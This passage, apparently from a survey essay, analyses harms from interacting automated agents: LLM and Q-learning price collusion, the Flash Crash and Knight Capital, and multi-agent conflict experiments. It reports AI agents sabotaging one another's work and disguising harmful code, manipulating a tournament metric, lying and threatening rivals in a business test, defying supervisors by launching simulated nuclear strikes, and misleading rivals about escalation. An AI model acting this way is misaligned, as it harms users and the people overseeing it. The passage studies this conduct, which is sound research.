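Mixing the models did not significantly change the level of collusion on average. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than their members' single-model markets, because Gemini started and settled at the highest prices. Markets with Claude were less collusive, because Claude started lower and followed its rivals down. Only the markets with all four models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), cited by Lee, also found about as much collusion between models from different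 companies as between copies of one model, in a separate experiment where pairs of sellers chose quantities instead of prices.

Keppo and colleagues' results differ from Lee's partly because they varied the agents' goals and information, while Lee gave every agent the same goal and information and varied only the model. Together, the studies suggest that differences in goals and information make it harder to keep prices high than differences in models do.

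Lee also found that in mixed markets DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to raise the price but earned the least of the three models that colluded, because the others charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once the market had settled, a Gemini agent responded to a new price cut by lowering its own price only about one time in five, so the threat of retaliation is very unlikely to have kept prices high in these markets. They resemble an older pattern that economists call price leadership, in which one firm holds a high price and the others charge slightly less.

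Bichler and colleagues found a related pattern in the market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. One agent read the full price history before setting its price each round. The other kept a list of probabilities for different prices and couldn't see its rival's prices. The first agent held its price high, and the second learned to charge just below it. Occasionally the first agent dropped its price to win some customers, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both sellers' prices stayed above cost.

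In the same study, prices depended heavily on how firms set up their agents. Two agents that chose a price each round from the full history kept prices high, even in this demanding market. Two agents that revised a list of probabilities every 25 rounds, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price. Neither set-up included an instruction to cooperate. Someone who inspected only the model and its prompt could miss what caused the difference in prices.

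### What the owners asked for and what they got

In most of these markets, each agent did roughly what its owner had asked, and customers paid higher prices as a result. This shows that harm can arise while every agent follows instructions. The Q-learning programs are the clearest case because the researchers could calculate how close each one came to the best possible response to its rivals.

The language models followed the same instruction less competently. Lee's GPT sellers priced themselves out of the market, and the Gemini sellers lost money to their rivals that they might have kept by responding faster. These agents tried to do what their owners wanted and partly failed, so their behaviour reflects a lack of skill as well as bad incentives.

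A real owner's wishes are harder to know. Fish and colleagues imagine an honest merchant who asks GPT-4 whether it will collude with other sellers. When asked, GPT-4 said it would not and called collusion illegal and unethical. Merchants who believed this and delegated their pricing could still end up with near-monopoly prices. The agents would then have failed merchants who sincerely wanted to compete, but served those who wanted profit and asked only as a precaution. The simulated sellers had no goals beyond those in their prompts, so we can't use the experiments to distinguish these cases.

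An agent with rivals can keep prices high only if at least one other seller does too, as the petrol stations and the pairings of language models with Q-learning programs indicate. The sellers don't contribute equally to the high prices. In a market with Gemini and DeepSeek agents, replacing the Gemini agents would probably lower prices more than replacing the DeepSeek agents, even though the DeepSeek agents take the larger share of the profit.

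Nearly all the harm falls on customers, although some sellers are also hurt when they price above the monopoly level or lose business to followers that charge less. The pricing experiments therefore have little bearing on Christiano's claim, which is about harms that principals want to avoid. They are evidence against the hope that better models alone will solve the problem, because GPT-5.2 also kept prices high.

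## Market crashes and runaway feedback between automated systems

High prices benefit the sellers who charge them, but when automated systems drive a price up or down without limit, their owners often lose money too. Crashes and price spirals are therefore a better test of whether agents can jointly cause harm that their principals want to avoid. The best-documented cases involve programs that followed fixed rules and were much simpler than today's AI agents. Their simplicity makes it easier to work out what each program did and whether it would have done any damage alone.

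### Two booksellers

In spring 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than a million dollars each. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the two prices and worked out the sellers' pricing rules, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook charging $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this rate give about $23.7 million, close to bordeebook's actual peak of $23,698,655.93. The day after the peak, profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed with $134.97. At the same rate,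 bordeebook's price would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to rise from $134.97 to the peak.

Neither rule does any harm against a rival with a fixed price. If the rival charged $50, profnath's program would charge $49.92 and bordeebook's would charge $63.53, and both would stay there. When each program bases its price on the other's, prices grow without limit if the product of the two factors is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would halve their prices about every 200 rounds.

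Eisen guesses that profnath owned the book and wanted to undercut every other seller slightly. He thinks bordeebook probably didn't own a copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers. In that case, it would have to buy the book elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed a large markup. Both pricing rules make commercial sense, but presumably neither seller intended to ask millions for a textbook.

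The case therefore fits both the view that the agents were at fault and the view that their interaction was. An agent that understood its owner's aim would have stopped raising the price long before it reached $1 million. Even without that understanding, a $200 cap on profnath's price would have stopped bordeebook's at about $254.

Limits on trading can matter more than the traders' intelligence. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 study in which Gode and Sunder let programs bid at random in a simulated market. The programs did almost as well as people at matching buyers with sellers, but only when a rule barred them from making trades at a loss.

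### Half an hour in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 573 points, or about 5.5%, in five minutes. Schapiro (2010), then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave the Senate these figures two weeks later. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's executive summary and a *New York Times* article that names Waddell & Reed as the investment firm behind a large sale that afternoon.

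The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, with each contract worth about $55,000. High-frequency traders are the most important traders in the timeline. They are firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little at any one time.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 pm | Worries about Greek debt had pushed the Dow down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. |
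| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000. The price fell by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. The price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrank to about $58 million. |
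| 2:45:28 | The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. |
| From about 2:45 | Many firms' systems stopped trading shares. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finished while prices were rising fast. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares were back at normal prices. |

Waddell & Reed's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume is often reasonable, since a busy market usually has plenty of buyers. But on 6 May, high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding buyers.

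A simplified calculation shows how this selling could keep growing. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands another k times within the minute. Each sale then adds 1 + k contracts to the volume, and the program sells another 0.09 × (1 + k) contracts in the next minute. If k is 5, each sale leads to about half a sale in the next minute, and the effect dies out. If k is more than about 10, each sale leads to more than one, and selling keeps growing, as the book prices did. The regulators' summary gives no value for k, but it says that the program sold faster as volume rose.

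The trouble in individual shares had another cause. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause after a sudden price move, so that staff could check for bad data and decide whether to continue. This precaution is sensible for one firm, but when many paused at once, few buyers remained. Some sell orders, including automatic ones that small investors had placed to limit their losses, met placeholder offers to buy at a cent. Market makers post these offers only to satisfy a duty to quote a price.

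More than 98% of the shares traded still sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, but an investor whose order had sold at half price did not qualify because the difference was only 50%.

### The part played by the fastest traders

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined E-mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. It classified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. These made up about 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

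While the price was falling, these accounts traded much as they had on the previous three days. They tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell. On 6 May, this meant selling about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further. Slower market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause.

In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the published paper, however, they drew no causal conclusion from how the traders' holdings moved with prices, because holdings and prices affect each other.

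The finding that the programs' behaviour didn't change matters for the dispute over alignment, because a malfunction under stress would have let people blame the crash partly on faulty agents. Instead, the same strategy they had used on Monday without causing a crash probably helped to deepen Thursday's.

Trading firms can also get trapped in a race for speed. When news changes what a share is worth, the fastest trader can buy at the old price before slower ones update their offers. Aldridge summarises a 2015 analysis by Budish and colleagues, in which each firm has to invest in speed to avoid falling behind. Once every firm has invested, none has an advantage, and investors pay for the race through worse prices. The firms' incentives resemble those of the two sellers who both charge the low price, except that here the customers lose.

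### The dispute over the large sale

People who accept this timeline still disagree about how much the large sale mattered. In an early FOW article, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed says its sale was only 1% of the day's volume and that the market would normally absorb it easily. Lincoln Daily News reported that the exchange that runs the E-mini also thought the sale probably hadn't set off the plunge, and blamed widespread concern about the news.

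Sources disagree about how the program traded. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the program never sent orders that would execute immediately, which would mean it waited for buyers to accept its prices. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at whatever price is available.

Comparing investors who were selling to reduce their holdings with those who were buying to keep is a better test of whether the market could absorb the sale than the day's total volume, which counts every resale of the same contract. Between 2:32 and 2:45, these sellers sold over 80,000 contracts and these buyers bought about 50,000. The program made about 35,000 of the sales. Without them, and with everything else unchanged, buyers would have wanted slightly more contracts than sellers were offering.

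But the program sold its other 40,000 or so contracts after about 2:45, mostly while the price was rising. It followed the same rule during the crash and the recovery, so its selling can't explain the crash without the state of the market at the time. The regulators' report and the paper also don't independently confirm each other, because the report's account of the E-mini used an early version of the paper's analysis.

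A better program might well have prevented the crash. Waddell & Reed had previously sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using both people and programs that took price and time into account. This supports the view that the agents were at fault, although the program used on the day of the crash did exactly what the firm had set it to do. The systems that paused when prices fell are harder to fault, because each one protected its owner from trading on false data.

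The crash may not have been a one-off. Kirilenko and his co-authors write in an LSE Business Review post that a "flash rally" in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 renewed concern about sudden breakdowns in automated markets.

### One firm's faulty software

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its own software, without any other firm's program having to misfire or overreact. The SEC found that Knight had left a defective function it no longer meant to use in the software that sent out its orders. When Knight installed new code incorrectly, some orders triggered the old function, and the software kept trading because it no longer detected when an order had been filled.

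In 45 minutes, Knight's software made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

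Repairing Knight's software would have prevented the loss, while replacing the traders on the other side of these trades with different ones would have changed little. The case is therefore an ordinary fault in one system, even though it affected trading in 154 stocks and may at first have looked like a market-wide problem.

### How shared models could make traders sell together

The systems that paused in 2010 belonged to different firms, but they reacted to the same price falls in the same way. AI could make this kind of correlated behaviour more common if many firms use the same model.

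Suppose 100 firms trade a share, and each has a 10% chance of selling on any given day. On average, 10 of them sell. If they decide independently, the chance that 30 or more sell on the same day is about 1 in 40 million. Now suppose 30 of the firms use the same model and always make the same choice as each other. The average is still 10, but the chance that at least 30 sell on the same day rises to about 10%. Testing the firms separately would not reveal this danger, because each firm has a 10% chance of selling in both cases.

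Whether 30 sellers cause a crash depends on how many buyers there are and what the other traders do next. If other programs sell when the price falls, the first wave of sales can set off a second. Firms with different models can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same data, such as a false news report. Aldridge warns that AI traders may make the same errors because they share a model or data.

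A shared model doesn't always make a market less stable. If it recommended buying after a sharp fall, the firms that used it would buy together and help to stop the fall. Firms may also give the same model different instructions, and in the GPT-4 pricing experiments, a small change of wording noticeably altered prices. The risk depends on how similarly the firms' complete systems respond to bad news, and the number of firms using each model is only a rough guide to that. The crash of 2010 is good evidence that similar safety rules can make buyers withdraw all at once. This evidence makes a crash caused by a shared AI model plausible, but such a crash is still hypothetical.

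### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Automated traders can also harm other investors without a crash. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several programs have private information about what an asset is worth. They based the market on Albert Kyle's 1985 model.

A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price wants to buy it, but a large order pushes up the price and reveals what the trader knows. If several traders know the same thing, each has a reason to buy more before the others do. This competition moves the price close to the true value and leaves them little profit. If they all hold back, the price stays wrong for longer and they earn more, at the expense of people who trade without the information.

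Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs, like those in the pricing experiments. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, notes that the programs play the trading game repeatedly, so each can react to what happened earlier. The programs earned profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent".

One way they did this was through retaliation. The programs learned to trade cautiously as long as prices moved as expected. An unexpected price move suggested that one program had traded too aggressively, and the others responded by doing the same, which cut everyone's profits. In a January 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues report that this happens when there is little random trading and many investors pay no attention to new information. With a lot of random trading, an unexpected price move may be due to chance, so the programs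 can't reliably detect which of them has stopped trading cautiously.

Under other conditions, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. For example, suppose a cautious trade always earns 1, while an aggressive one gains 12 or loses 8 with equal probability, for an average of 2. After each trade, a program updates its score for that kind of trade to 80% of the old score plus 20% of the latest result. If it has correctly scored aggressive trades at 2, a single loss lowers that score to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−8) = 0, below the cautious trade's score of 1. The program then switches to cautious trades and, unless it experiments again, never finds out that the loss was bad luck. A lucky gain has a less lasting effect, because the program keeps making aggressive trades and eventually has enough losses to give them up.

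If all the programs learn in the same way, they are likely to develop the same bias. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, calls this "homogenized learning biases". Each owner benefits because the other programs make the same mistake, as with the pricing software that misjudges its customers.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion means a secret agreement, usually for a wrongful purpose, and that the Wharton paper itself says there was no agreement or intent. The objection is weak where the programs punish each other for trading too much, because tacit collusion needs no agreement. It is stronger where each program has given up on aggressive trades after some bad luck, because those programs aren't responding to one another. Other investors still lose money to them much as they would to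 a cartel.

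## Agents with conflicting instructions: sabotage, escalation and truces

Trading programs compete for the same profits, but they don't usually try to stop one another from working. Agents may sabotage one another when their principals want incompatible things, as when two governments claim the same island. A fight would use up some of what the principals could otherwise divide between them. If both principals would prefer a deal and both have loyal agents, it is puzzling that the agents would ever fight.

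### Why loyal agents miss a deal

Suppose a buyer's agent withholds a payment of 100, claiming the goods arrived damaged, and the supplier's agent threatens to sue. A lawsuit would cost each side 20. If the supplier has an even chance of winning, it would gain 50 − 20 = 30 on average by suing, and the buyer would also keep 30 on average. Both would do better with any settlement that pays the supplier between 30 and 70.

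Hidden information can prevent such a settlement. Suppose the supplier has photographs of the goods at dispatch, which the buyer's agent hasn't seen. The supplier would win 80% of the time with good photographs and 40% with poor ones, so suing is worth either 60 or 20 to it. The buyer's agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the photographs are good. If it offers 60, the supplier accepts either way and the buyer keeps 40. If it offers 20, a supplier with poor photographs accepts and the buyer keeps 80, but a supplier with good ones sues and leaves the buyer with nothing on average. The buyer's agent makes the low offer because it is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0 = 56, which is more than 40. As a result, the two sides go to court in three cases out of ten and waste 40 each time.

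Neither agent has served its principal badly. The supplier's agent can't expect the buyer to take its word, because a dishonest agent would say the same thing. To be believed, it would have to show the photographs, which might help the buyer prepare for court.

Agents can also miss a deal when nobody can enforce a promise. Suppose the supplier has to sue by tomorrow, and the buyer's agent offers to pay 50 next month if the supplier lets the deadline pass. After the deadline, the buyer could keep the money. The supplier's agent does better to sue now for an average of 30, although both sides would prefer to settle for 50. Two firms can avoid this by signing a settlement that a court will enforce. Governments often can't, so a country that is losing power may attack a rising rival while it still has a chance of winning, rather than rely on the rival's promise to make no demands later.

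The third cause is a mistaken belief that the other side is hostile. In the earlier example of two nations guarding undersea cables, waiting is worth 6 to each system if the other waits and 2 if the other acts, while acting is worth 4 if the other waits and 3 if it acts. If a system thinks the other will act with probability p, acting is better when 4(1 − p) + 3p is more than 6(1 − p) + 2p, which is true when p is above two thirds. Two systems that both prefer peace will therefore fight if each thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. Each will then probably treat the other's action as proof that it was right to expect an attack.

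An agent that understands others well should make this last mistake less often. But good judgement can't make an unenforceable promise safe to accept.

### Three agents and one piece of software

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment based on a conflict of this kind that it had seen in real use of its models. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same software from Python to another programming language. Each copy had a different target language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. The copies ran on separate virtual machines and could all change the software, which was on a fourth. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

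Any one of these agents working alone would presumably have converted the software without hurting anyone. Together, they got in one another's way, and with every model Anthropic tested, they soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of the shared machine, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: force, if one agent shut the others out; passivity, if all but one gave up; truce, if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict; and unsettled, if none of these happened. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached some settlement within two hours.

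The 98% figure covers only how the conflicts ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access and called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues". But it also worried that an endless fight would make the software unusable.

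The agents' belief that the others were hostile is easy to explain. Suppose an agent finds that another has overwritten its work. It thinks 5% of the agents it might meet are saboteurs, who always do this, and that honest agents do it by accident 2% of the time. The chance that the other agent is a saboteur is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or about 72%. In the cable example, that would be enough to start a fight. But if honest agents in this situation often have conflicting instructions, and so overwrite one another's work 80% of the time, the chance is only about 6%. An agent that overlooks this possibility will mistake an honest agent with a different task for a saboteur.

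The episodes that ended well fit this explanation. In these, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions, and many then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals.

The saboteurs were following their instructions but probably not doing what their users wanted, since someone who asks for software in Rust doesn't normally want an agent to attack a colleague's work. This supports the view that the agents were at fault, as does the large difference between models that faced the same incentives. Yet a developer who tested each agent alone might never have found the fault, which Anderson calls overeagerness. Anderson expects that, as training pushes agents harder to complete tasks, subtler mistakes could set off surprising conflicts,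 even between agents that are supposed to cooperate.

### What the truces cost

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to compare how well the software performed in each language, and agreed to let the winner take over. In the case Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

Whether the agents were disloyal depends on what their users would have accepted. Suppose each user values working software at 9 if it is in the language they asked for, working software in another language at 5, and unusable software at 0. An endless fight leaves every user with 0. In a fair contest, each user gets 9 a third of the time and 5 otherwise, or about 6.3 on average. A user who understood the situation would have told their agent to join the contest.

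An agent that loses the tournament may still prefer to fight. Suppose it thinks that using force would give it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of wrecking the software. Fighting on is then worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 to its user, while conceding is worth 5. If the agents expect one another to reason this way, the tournament can't end the dispute. Each user benefits from having an agent that will keep its word, even if this later means disobeying the user by putting another user's task first.

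This defence fails if one user could not compromise. If a client's contract requires TypeScript, software in Rust may be useless, and the TypeScript agent has conceded everything. The agents could not have known this without asking. Asking might have taken a few hours, but the users could then have traded things that the agents had no authority to offer, such as money or a later deadline.

The contest also gave an advantage to the better negotiator. The Rust agent, which served its own user well throughout, looked for a performance measure that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". If its choice raised Rust's chance of winning to 90% and left the others with 5% each, the other users' average would drop from 6.3 to 5.2. Those users would still do better than in an endless fight, so their agents had reason to accept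 an unfair contest.

A user who loses this way might call the truce collusion, since three agents agreed among themselves to set aside what two users had asked for. Anderson describes the resulting dilemma for developers, who want agents to stick to their assigned goals when a group tries to draw them into something else, but not so firmly that they start a turf war.

Training an agent to protect its principal from being cheated can lead it to cheat the people it deals with. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete to make money. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to other training specific to business. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either.

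### War games with early language models

Researchers can't test whether AI agents would start a real war, so they put them in war games, simulated conflicts with rules about what each side can do. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents lead eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, all eight agents ran on the same model. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions.

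Each day, the agents could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate language model then described the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. One began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack, and one with no crisis.

Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All the models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant decline in its score over the 14 days. With GPT-3.5, the average score in the scenario without a crisis rose from about 10 to 26. Military strength grew with every model in every scenario, although the agents could have gained political stability by disarming.

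GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike. Strikes made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% for GPT-4-Base. In one GPT-3.5 simulation, the nation Red attacked the nation Purple because Purple had acquired nuclear weapons. Red's goal was to remove the threat and dominate the region, which resembles the reasoning of a country that goes to war before its rival grows stronger.

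The scores can make a peaceful simulation look warlike. Posturing counts for 4 points, so it takes two acts of de-escalation to cancel out one act of posturing. GPT-4 averaged nearly 10 points in the scenario with no crisis, even though it took no violent actions. The counts of violent and nuclear actions are better evidence because they don't depend on how many points the researchers assigned.

It is hard to tell from these results whether the agents followed instructions. The prompts gave each nation a history and goals, which for some nations included changing the world order and for others preserving it. But the prompts didn't specify how much risk a nation would accept to reach its goals, so we can't tell whether Red's attack was consistent with its instructions. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals.

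Other simulated agents clearly disobeyed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which models defied their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. This is an ordinary alignment failure, regardless of what the other side did.

### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a longer and more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

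Every turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's cities.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes short of all-out nuclear war. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, for example on major cities. No leader chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating option they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of their decisions.

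All-out nuclear war happened three times, and Gemini deliberately chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that randomly made some nuclear-level actions more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Payne reports this but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the top level. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises him for glossing over the difference between deliberate and accidental escalation. It also points out that both games ended immediately, so neither side could respond after learning that the escalation was unintended.

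All three causes of costly conflict appear in these games. The accident rule created hidden information, because only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Leaders could have told their rivals, but some preferred to let them believe the escalation was deliberate. Promises were unreliable. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but it went further than announced in 70% of mid-level actions and 60% of high-level ones. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the leaders considered acting before the balance shifted.

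Mistaken beliefs also did damage, though sometimes because a leader thought its rival was more peaceful than it was. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Its rivals had come to expect restraint, and several failed to predict that it would escalate near the deadline. By contrast, when GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns.

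### How much of the escalation comes from the game

The rules of Payne's game reward escalation. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with a large enough lead wins. Each leader therefore has a reason to go slightly further than its rival, much as each of the two sellers has a reason to charge slightly less. Threats of a strategic strike gain little territory until one side has used a nuclear weapon, which gives leaders another reason to use one. The rules count lost territory and forces but not civilian deaths.

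The prompts also encourage escalation. Leaders in the alliance crisis read that backing down will make allies defect, and those in another scenario read that failure to strike first "means certain destruction". A loyal agent that believed this might well attack. The models saw only descriptions of the options, without the numbers behind them, so they couldn't simply calculate the best move. Even so, the games are better evidence about what agents do when their instructions reward escalation than about what they would do by default.

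*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, September 2026) describes an experiment that tested the effect of the goal more directly. AI players led two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times. The players could also describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, so the researchers don't know which difference from Payne's game explains the restraint in the first two versions.

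If the result holds up, it supports the view that incentives and instructions cause the harm, because the same models behaved peacefully until one side received a goal that the other couldn't accept. The models would still be partly at fault, because a good adviser would point out that a government trying to win a border dispute rarely wants to win it if that means a nuclear war.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models single questions about nuclear policy, without an opponent, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In questions about a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models recommend threats or use more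 often, by up to 8 percentage points. When asked the same crisis question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

Repetition could account for a large part of the gap between 2% of answers and 95% of games, so an adviser that seems safe when asked once may not be safe over a long crisis. Payne's games involved about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one strike. The rules, the opponents and the choice of models could account for the rest of the gap.

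The model that describes what happens can also cause escalation. In the game by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 described the consequences of each day's actions, so an alarming summary could have provoked the agents. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this as one way such games can fail. He argues that war games are useful for exposing dangerous behaviour but can't establish that a model is safe to use. By the same reasoning, a game in which agents escalate shows that they can do so under those conditions, but not how often they would in a real crisis.

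People escalate in war games too, so high rates of escalation alone don't show that AI agents are worse. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar games tend to be more cautious. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But those models are now old, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues, who tested newer models, had people face the same decisions. History is a poor substitute for that comparison. No country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but Payne notes that the record covers only about 80 years and that luck may have played a part.

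## Agents with the same task: conformity, congestion and group misconduct

Unlike the nations in the war games, agents working on the same task usually have no reason to fight, so clashing goals are a less likely explanation for any harm they do together. Researchers can also give the same task to a single agent and see whether it behaves better or worse than the group.

### How a group gets stuck on an opinion its members disfavour

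De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested whether language models, like people, sometimes go along with a majority against their own inclination. They gave each of 50 agents one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the opinions the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents in a group all ran on the same model and had no memory, even of their own last answer. The researchers measured how agents responded to such lists for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

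Let m be the majority's lead, meaning the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. If 40 of 50 agents support A, m is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For almost all models and opinions, the probability that an agent picks A is close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1 as A's lead grows. The parameter β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent answers at random, and as β increases, its answer follows the majority more sharply. The agents' own bias, h, works like an extra lead for the opinion they favour. An agent with h = 0.2 responds to an even split as an unbiased agent would to a 60–40 majority for A.

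With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent picks A about 69% of the time if the others are evenly split, but only about 6% of the time if 47 of the 50 agents support B. At 6%, about three of the 50 agents pick A on average, which is the number that already support it. The group therefore stays with B, although every member leans towards A.

To find how strong the bias can be before such a group escapes, count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1. An agent's average answer is then 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(β(m + h)). The group is at rest when this average matches the lead that the agents see:

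m = tanh(β(m + h)).

Suppose the agents favour A, so h is positive, but B leads by x, so m = −x. The condition becomes x = tanh(β(x − h)). Solving it for h gives

h = x − artanh(x)/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The group can be at rest with B ahead only if some x satisfies this equation, so the strongest bias that still allows it is the maximum of the right-hand side. The slope of that side is 1 − 1/(β(1 − x²)), which is zero when x² = 1 − 1/β. Writing s for this value of x gives the limit

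h_c = s − artanh(s)/β, with s = √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, s is about 0.71, artanh(s) is about 0.88, and h_c is about 0.27. A bias towards A below h_c can leave the group stuck on B, while a stronger one always brings it back to A. If β is 1 or less, any bias towards A always brings the group back. A bias of 0.27 is substantial, since agents with it would pick A about 74% of the time when the others are evenly split.

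The outcome also depends on how many agents initially support each option. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the group tends to settle on B if more than about 72% of the agents initially support B, and on A if fewer do. A stuck group can switch by chance, but this may take a very long time.

### What counts as aligned in the opinion experiment

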